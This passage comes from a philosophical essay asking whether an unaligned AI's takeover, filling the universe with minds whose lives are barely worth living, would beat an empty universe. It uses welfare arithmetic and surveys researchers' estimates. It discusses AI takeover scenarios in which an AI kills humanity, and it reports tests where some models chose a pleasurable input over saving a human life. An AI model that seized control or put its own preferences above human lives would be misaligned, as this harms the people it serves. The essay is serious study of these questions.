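| Nonsensical input | −0.04 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
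| Helping with deception or fraud | −1.13 |
| Violent threats from the user | −1.33 |
| Attempts to make the model break its rules | −1.63 |

Most of the routine work in the table scores within a point of zero, but the size of a score depends on the scale the researchers used. The low scores therefore don't show that AI workers would have bland lives, with mild enjoyment of data formatting and mild dislike of tedium. A score of 0.50 is small compared with 2.30, but we have no way to compare it with a human pleasure. If models did feel something, all these scores could represent intense feelings, or all could represent feelings too faint for us to imagine.

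The study also found that, within each company's range, the larger models had clearly negative scores in a higher share of conversations than the smaller ones. This gives no support to the idea that minds naturally settle just above zero as they grow more capable. It doesn't mean that a superintelligence would be miserable, since the study compared only a few models from each company, all trained to be assistants.

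Ren and colleagues also created "euphorics", inputs designed to be as attractive to a model as possible. One was a passage about warm sunlight, freshly baked bread and the hand of a loved one. Others were images that look like random noise to us, but in which models reported seeing kittens and baby pandas. In contrived tests, some models chose a euphoric passage over saving a human life. The researchers used only the models' choices to design euphorics, but they also made the models describe themselves as happier and respond more cheerfully. This suggests that the different measures track something in common.

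It's much less clear that any of this involves feeling. Language models learn from human writing, in which people like gratitude and dislike threats. A model that had only learned to continue such writing would produce thanks for a kind user and complaints for a cruel one. Companies then train models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, so we would expect low scores for fraud and high ones for creative work even in a system that felt nothing. This shared training could also explain why a model's reports agree with its choices. Ren and colleagues say that current models are "not necessarily conscious".

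*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes stricter tests. Several measures of a model's state should agree, and the state should predict what the model does outside the situation that produced it. If researchers retrain a model to be in a better or worse state, it should behave differently from the original when both continue the same conversation. This would help rule out the possibility that the model was only playing along with the mood of the conversation. But a system could pass all these tests and still feel nothing, because they test only how it works and behaves.

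Another approach borrows from research on animals. A hermit crab that leaves a good shell only after a strong electric shock is weighing the shock against the shell, which is some evidence that the shock hurts. Researchers can look for similar trade-offs in a language model without asking it how it feels. Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* describes a study in which nine language models played a game for points, and some options came with a penalty of pain or a reward of pleasure. But the crab receives a shock, while the model only reads that it will feel pain. If the model gives up points to avoid the pain, it may simply be imitating what a person would do.

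Whether an AI has pleasure also depends on what pleasure is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss programs that use a language model to remember events, make plans and act on them. They suspect that these programs have no pleasure if pleasure is a distinctive feeling that enjoyable experiences share. If pleasure is instead a matter of having the right attitude to an experience, such as wanting it to continue, there is a better case that the programs have it. The scores for liking and disliking would then be more relevant, but only if the models have experiences to take an attitude towards.

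### How likely is a bland result?

None of these writers predicts that an unaligned AI would typically create muzak-and-potatoes lives. Barnett expects conscious AIs to get satisfaction from reaching their goals, but he doesn't say the satisfaction would be faint. Sotala and Gloor expect pain where pain is useful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect mostly empty space and machinery, though they don't rule out something better. In 2009 Yudkowsky thought a future without inherited human values would very likely contain almost nothing of worth. The supplement to the 2025 book is less definite. It puts the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at well under 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still, but Yudkowsky and Soares say they would not be shocked if it did.

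A bland future also requires three things to be true at once: an unaligned AI creates large numbers of sentient minds, their lives are painless, and their pleasures are faint. If the first has a 50% chance, and each of the others has a 50% chance given those before it, the probability of a bland future is one in eight. These numbers are only an illustration, but someone who calls blandness the typical case has to assign much higher probabilities to all three, and evidence for doing so is hard to find.

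The lives of an AI's workers could average close to zero without any of them being bland. Half might live at +50 and the other half at −48, for an average of 1, the same as in World Z. People may expect blandness because they know nothing about what alien minds would feel and zero seems like a sensible middle guess, but a guess about the average doesn't imply that each mind would feel almost nothing.

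## Is a bland future made by an unaligned AI better than an empty universe?

Suppose an unaligned AI did fill the universe with minds like Dot's. Comparing that universe with an empty one returns us to the question of World Z and the neutral level. But people who ask whether a takeover would be better than nothing often have a different comparison in mind, such as human extinction, a universe that aliens settle later, or the splendid future that humanity has missed. The same bland future can look good compared with one of these and terrible compared with another.

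### Extinction as zero

Moorhouse and MacAskill, who set near-term extinction at zero, give the value 1 to a "best feasible future", which is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. To place a bland future on this scale, we look for a gamble that is exactly as good as having the bland future for certain. If the gamble offers a chance *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise, the bland future is worth

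*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Suppose both futures contain the same number of lives, at level 100 in the best one and level 1 in the bland one. On the total view, with the neutral level at 0, the bland future is worth 1% as much as the best one. Someone who accepts this should prefer a 2% chance of the best future and a 98% chance of extinction to the certainty of the bland future.

With the neutral level at 2, no such gamble exists, because extinction is already better than the bland future. We can ask instead what chance *q* of the best future would make it worth risking the bland one rather than accepting extinction. The lives are now worth 98 and −1, so the break-even point is

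98*q* = 1 − *q*

which gives *q* = 1/99. On the scale from extinction to the best future, the bland future is worth −1/98, or about −0.01.

Extinction also needs a careful definition when an AI might replace us. Moorhouse and MacAskill define it as the end of the human population without a "morally valuable successor". Suppose an AI kills everyone and creates a trillion people like Dot. It is better to count any beings whose lives matter morally as successors, and then ask whether those lives are good. If only beings with good lives counted, anyone who thinks Dot's life is bad would have to treat this future as extinction and value it at exactly 0. A universe of tortured machines would be worth 0 too. Moorhouse and MacAskill can't mean this, since they give the worst feasible future a value of −1 or lower.

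### A tiny fraction of something enormous

The values 0.01 and −0.01 are both close to zero compared with the best feasible future, but the difference between them is large in absolute terms. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources used, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would be worth one 20-billionth of the best feasible future. A future worth 0.001% of the best would therefore be as good as 200,000 galaxies full of ideal societies, and one worth −0.001% would be as bad as those galaxies are good.

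They also describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at any one time are wonderfully happy, free to live almost as they like, and at peace. They give it an illustrative value of 0.0001 if there is no limit to how good a future can be, and 0.8 if value levels off. Few of us would call such a world neutral at either value. Similarly, in an online discussion about what would count as an acceptable result from advanced AI, one participant said they would personally be happy with a future that had 0.00002% of the attainable value, even though it would be far worse than one with 20% if value depends on the number of galaxies.

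Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term "existential catastrophe" for a future of near-zero value. This could describe an empty universe, a slightly good bland future or a slightly bad one. Grouping them together matters little when the question is how to reach the best future, because all three lack nearly all of its value, but it doesn't help someone choose among them.

One of their models shows how a future can lose so much value by treating value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034. They note that the total view is also multiplicative, so even a cosmically large future could have a value barely above zero if it contained the wrong kind of beings.

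But multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a result below 0, so on this model a bland future can be nearly worthless but never worse than nothing. In the formula *N*(*w* − *z*), however, the second factor can be negative. The model is useful for seeing how far a bland future falls short of the best one, but it leaves out the possibility of negative value, which worries people who put the neutral level above Dot.

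### If aliens would use the resources instead

In 2024, Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, asked whether a world with a misaligned AI "rounds to zero" or still has substantial value. Greenblatt thought that control by a misaligned AI would be considerably better than nobody ever making much use of distant galaxies, but probably somewhat worse than no spacefaring civilisation ever coming from Earth, because aliens might then use those galaxies. In 2018, a commenter on Christiano's essay had gone further, arguing that if valuable alien life could exist in the region we might settle, an expanding AI with no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed us all.

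To see what this does to a bland future, suppose that the AI would create *N* lives at level 1. If humanity dies out first, there is a 50% chance that aliens will arrive and create *N* lives at level 10, and otherwise the region stays empty. On the total view, the bland future is better than extinction when

*N*(1 − *z*) > ½*N*(10 − *z*)

which holds only if *z* is below −8. Without the aliens, it was enough for *z* to be below 1. With the neutral level at 0, the bland future is worth *N* and extinction is worth 5*N*, so one can think that Dot's life is good and still prefer extinction to a universe full of people like her. If the aliens were certain to come, the two populations would be the same size and the neutral level would drop out altogether.

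This reverses if the aliens are few or their lives are worse than Dot's. Soares reasoned in 2022 that if intelligent life evolves easily, ambitious species will claim most of the universe, and new species can appear only early, before everything is taken. Humans seem to have appeared fairly early, which he counted as weak-to-moderate evidence that aliens exist. He expected the nearest to be more than 100 million light-years away. Even so, he thought a region about 250 million light-years in radius around Earth was at stake in how we build AI.

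Soares guessed that a universe arranged as a random alien species would wish on reflection would be much better than an empty one, and that sadistic aliens are fairly rare. But he put the chance that many advanced alien species are sentient at only about a quarter to a third, assuming his picture of consciousness had no huge mistakes. He also guessed that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, so we might be replaced by another species' paperclip maximiser. He still found it plausible that people would, on reflection, prefer a universe with unconscious aliens to an empty one because of the aliens' strange cultures and long history, although a hedonist would value the two equally.

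We might also compare a takeover with never building superintelligent AI. Soares thought never building it would be a terrible waste, and unlikely. But his odds imply about an 82% chance of a future he would call a utopia if humans carry on without it and are not overrun by aliens. Anyone deciding whether to build a dangerous AI should compare the bland future with a forecast like this, not with an empty universe, unless nobody else would ever live there.

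### What people have guessed

Soares worked with his colleague Rob Bensinger, who proposed sorting possible futures into seven classes. "Full" in the table means a civilisation has used all the resources it can reach.

| Class | How good it is |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | at least 95% of the value the future could have had |
| Weak Utopia | less than that, but at least as good as a universe full of glorious human civilisations |
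| Pretty Good | at least as good as a universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a great deal of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | in the same range, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | about as bad as is physically possible |

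A future of minds like Dot's would be Conscious Meh if the neutral level is 0 and a Weak Dystopia if the level is 2. We must know whether a bland future is better than nothing before we can choose its class, so we can't use the classes to find out.

Conscious Meh also covers a very wide range of futures. If a fairly happy person in 2022 was at level 50 and the neutral level is 0, it would include both a universe full of lives at 49 and one full of lives at 1, though the first is 49 times as good as the second. Someone who forecasts a "meh" future therefore isn't necessarily forecasting lives barely worth living.

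Soares was highly confident that a misaligned AI would produce Unconscious Meh. He was about 90% sure that if we built hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. In 2025 he still expected few or no conscious minds.

One reader was surprised by his confidence, and gave 10% to Conscious Meh, 60% to Unconscious Meh and 30% to Weak Dystopia. The reader noted that companies often train AIs to predict people, or to pursue other targets that involve people but differ from what we value. If a powerful AI pushes such a target to an extreme, the result may include human-like minds in conditions nobody would choose. Someone replied that far more of the arrangements of matter related to predicting humans are unconscious than conscious. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could also be excellent at predicting people, and would not need to create any.

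The reader's probabilities don't yet tell us whether the future is good on average. Let *m* be the average value of a Conscious Meh future and −*d* the average value of a Weak Dystopia, with an unconscious future at 0. The expected value is

0.1*m* − 0.3*d*

which is positive only if *m* is more than three times *d*. If the conscious futures are bland and worth 1, the dystopias must be no worse than −⅓ on average. If the conscious futures are worth 30, the dystopias can be as bad as −10.

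Christiano's 2018 estimate was more hopeful. He guessed that if we fail to align AI, an AI that flourishes on its own terms would recover 25% of the expected value we had lost, though he thought further reflection could lower this to 0% or raise it above 90%. If an aligned future is worth 100 and extinction 0, the AI's future would be worth about 25, far more than a bland future at 1. But 25 is an average, and it could mean that one AI in four would make a future as good as an aligned one while the other three would make nothing of value, in which case none of them would produce bland lives.

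He also had a much stricter test for whether an AI would be a "good successor". He would have to prefer giving it control to a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. On the same scale, its future would have to be worth more than 90. A future worth 80 would fail, even though it would be much better than an empty universe.

In the discussion that Neyman started, Greenblatt's guesses were lower than Christiano's but still positive. He thought that human control would achieve about two thirds of the value that his own control would, and AI control about a ninth, which makes AI control worth about a sixth as much as human control. He stressed that he had very little confidence in these numbers. They also excluded what he called acausal trade, in which civilisations that can never communicate still cooperate because each can work out what the other would do. When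 he included it, he thought that perhaps half the value of AI control came from such trade and the other half from the AI itself being valuable.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on decision theory, asked why Greenblatt took these values to be positive. Dai was very uncertain, but his best guess was that a universe under a misaligned AI would have negative expected value, partly because he gave some weight to views that prioritise preventing suffering. He also feared that such an AI would compete with better civilisations for influence over vulnerable AIs elsewhere. Because our universe may be a small part of everything that exists, he thought this harm could outweigh any good the AI did here. Greenblatt replied that if our universe is such a small part, other civilisations should also care less about what happens in it, so the AI would have less to trade with.

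Greenblatt allowed that the worst use of a given amount of computing power might be five times as bad as the best use is good, but he saw no strong reason to expect an AI to aim at the worst. He mostly expected roughly no value, with some chance of some value. He thought any suffering the AI caused by accident would be much less intense than the happiness someone could create on purpose.

Dai and Greenblatt were therefore not arguing about the neutral level. If Dai thought Dot's life was slightly good, he would still worry about suffering and about harm elsewhere. If Greenblatt thought it was slightly bad, he could still hope for trade, or for an AI that valued something worthwhile. By contrast, Sotala wrote in 2018 that if we ended up with an unaligned AI, he would be happy as long as it didn't create much more suffering. Both a universe of people like Dot and an empty universe would meet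 that condition.

### Takeover, extinction and alignment

We can compare the three futures life by life if we assume that the aligned future and the bland future contain the same number of people. The table gives the value per life on the total view, with aligned lives at level 100 and bland lives at 1.

| | Neutral level 0 | Neutral level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned future | 100 | 98 |
| Bland future | 1 | −1 |
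| Empty universe | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned minus bland | 99 | 99 |
| Bland minus empty | 1 | −1 |

Raising the neutral level from 0 to 2 turns the bland future from good to bad but leaves it 99 points worse than the aligned one. If the alternative to a takeover is an aligned future, someone can work to prevent the takeover without deciding whether a life of muzak and potatoes is good or bad.

The neutral level affects whether it is more important to prevent a takeover or to prevent extinction, but the difference is small. With the neutral level at 0, we lose 99 points per life in a takeover and 100 in extinction. With the neutral level at 2, we lose 99 and 98. Christiano made a related point in 2018 to a commenter who thought paperclips weren't so bad, because humanity would at least have left a permanent mark on the universe. Christiano agreed that this was better than extinction, but replied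 that even if a universe of paperclips were halfway between extinction and flourishing, it would be nearly as important to avoid it. On our scale, we would still lose 50 points out of 100.

One might worry that if bland lives are bad, we should stop trying to prevent extinction, since the survivors could go on to build the AI. Let *p* be the probability that survival ends in a bland takeover, and suppose that it otherwise leads to an aligned future. Survival is then worth

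(1 − *p*)(100 − *z*) + *p*(1 − *z*) = 100 − *z* − 99*p*

per life. If a takeover is as likely as not, this is 50.5 with the neutral level at 0 and 48.5 with it at 2. With the neutral level at 2, survival becomes worse than extinction only if *p* is above 98/99, or about 99%. A person who thinks we have even a 5% chance of an aligned future can leave the value of bland lives undecided and still try to prevent extinction.

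When alignment is no longer possible, the neutral level decides whether a bland future is better than an empty one. Engineers might discover that an AI is about to launch its first ships, and that the only way to stop them would also kill everyone on Earth. If the AI would otherwise kill everyone and replace them with people like Dot, the engineers have to choose between those two futures. But this assumes that they know what the AI will do and that no aliens will ever come. Engineers who had just lost control of an AI would have little reason to trust their predictions about it.

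An aligned future may also be worth much less than 100. An aligned AI does what the people in charge of it want, and they may want the wrong things. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that future people might own digital beings and use them as they please, as we do with software, and that these beings could be much worse off than they might have been. People could even design their descendants to be content with "tragically mediocre circumstances". So an aligned civilisation might produce its own version of muzak and potatoes. If its people lived at level 3, the gap between the two futures would shrink from 99 points to 2, and the neutral level would still not affect it.

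### When the AI creates more minds than we would

All this changes if the populations are different sizes, just as it did with World A and World Z. Suppose the AI creates *k* bland lives for every life in the aligned future. On the total view, the bland future is better when

*k*(1 − *z*) > 100 − *z*

The table solves this for several values of *k*.

| Bland lives for each aligned life | The bland future is better than the aligned one if the neutral level is |
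|---|---|
| 1 | (never better) |
| 10 | below −10 |
| 100 | below 0 |
| 200 | below about 0.5 |
| 1,000 | below about 0.9 |

An AI could easily fill more of the universe than we would. The common-sense utopia has only a hundred billion people at a time, because most of us see no need for more. Suppose humans would fill one galaxy with excellent lives, while the AI would fill all 20 billion galaxies it could reach with lives like Dot's. Each galaxy would hold the same number of people. On the total view, the AI's future is 200 million times as good as ours if the neutral level is 0, and about 200 million times as bad as ours is good if the neutral level is 2. In this case, someone who holds the total view can't choose between takeover and alignment without first deciding whether Dot's life is good.

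The AI might also create more people with the same resources. If a bland mind needs a thousandth as much energy as an excellent one, then *k* is 1,000, and the bland future is better on the total view whenever the neutral level is below about 0.9. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the best population on this view might be vast numbers of beings with comparatively low welfare. But an aligned civilisation that held the total view could build the same low-energy minds, and would look for a design that produced more well-being per unit of energy. The best design might be anything from a planet that lasts for an epoch to a simple blissful experience in a computer the size of a sugar cube. It would be a strange coincidence if an AI that didn't care about well-being had chosen it. The AI's advantage in these examples comes from human reluctance to do what the total view recommends.

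Creating fewer minds than we would brings the value of the AI's future closer to zero, but doesn't change whether it is positive or negative. If a trillion people at level 1 are better than an empty universe, then a thousand are also better, but by less, and the same holds if they are worse.

### Rare futures can matter more than the typical one

So far, the AI has always produced a bland future, but nobody can be sure of that. Suppose we are 98% confident that an unaligned AI would produce a future worth exactly 0. We also give a 1% chance to a wonderful future at +100 and a 1% chance to a horrible one at −500. The expected value is

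0.98 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 + 0.01 × (−500) = −4

The takeover's average value is well below zero, even though its typical outcome is neutral. All of the loss comes from a horrible future that is very unlikely. That future is five times as bad here as the wonderful one is good, the ratio Greenblatt guessed for the worst and best uses of computing power. At this ratio, the two extremes cancel out only if the horrible future is a fifth as likely as the wonderful one.

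The table shows the expected value per life if bland lives are at level 1, wonderful lives at 100 and horrible lives at −500, with the same number of lives in each future. The first row includes the 1% chance of horror. The second row adds that 1% to the chance of the bland future instead.

| | Neutral level 0 | Neutral level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of the horrible future | −3.02 | −5.02 |
| No chance of the horrible future | +1.99 | −0.01 |

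Moving the neutral level by 2 points changes the expected value by 2, while removing the 1% chance of a horrible future changes it by about 5. The risk of torment therefore deserves at least as much attention as the value of faint pleasure in judging whether an unaligned AI would be better than an empty universe. With the neutral level at 0, the takeover is better than an empty universe only if the chance of the horrible future is below about 0.4%.

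The result also depends on how bad the rare future is. If Greenblatt is right that accidental suffering would be much less intense, the bad case might be −5 instead of −500, and the expected value in the first example would be +0.95. Dai could answer that suffering deserves extra weight. If we count −500 as −1,000, the expected value in that example is −9. These probabilities are all invented, and nobody has a reliable way to tell a 1% chance of horror from a 0.1% chance, though that difference can decide whether the expected value is positive or negative.

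On the total view, it makes no difference whether one person in ten thousand is certain to be tormented or there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that everyone is. But the difference can matter a great deal if there is a limit to how good a future can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish views that subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit from views that treat good and bad separately. They find it more natural to treat them separately, because otherwise a tiny change can matter too much. For example, a million galaxies of good things and a million of equally bad things might cancel out. Adding one solar system of happy people could then turn a future as good as extinction into one nearly as good as possible.

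To see what happens when we keep them apart, suppose that *x* points of good add

*x* / (*x* + 10¹⁰)

to a future's value, which can never exceed 1. With the neutral level at 0, the trillion people in World Z bring it to about 0.99, so it is already close to the limit. Now suppose that some of them might be in torment at −900. On one version of the view, the bad has a limit too and follows the same formula. On another, it has no limit, and each 10¹⁰ points of bad subtract 1.

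| View | One person in 10,000 is in torment | A 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone is |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 9.1 × 10¹¹ | 9.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Good and bad both have limits | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Only good has a limit | −8 | −8 |

When both the good and the bad have limits, the small chance of universal torment hardly matters, because a trillion tormented people are barely worse than a hundred million. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible, since it seems any bad world could be made twice as bad. They think limiting only the good, and counting it separately from the bad, is perhaps the least implausible view of this kind. On that view, World Z with one tormented person in ten thousand is much worse than an empty universe, even though every other life is good. Doubling its population in the same proportions would double the torment but add almost nothing to the good, lowering its value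 from −8 to −17.
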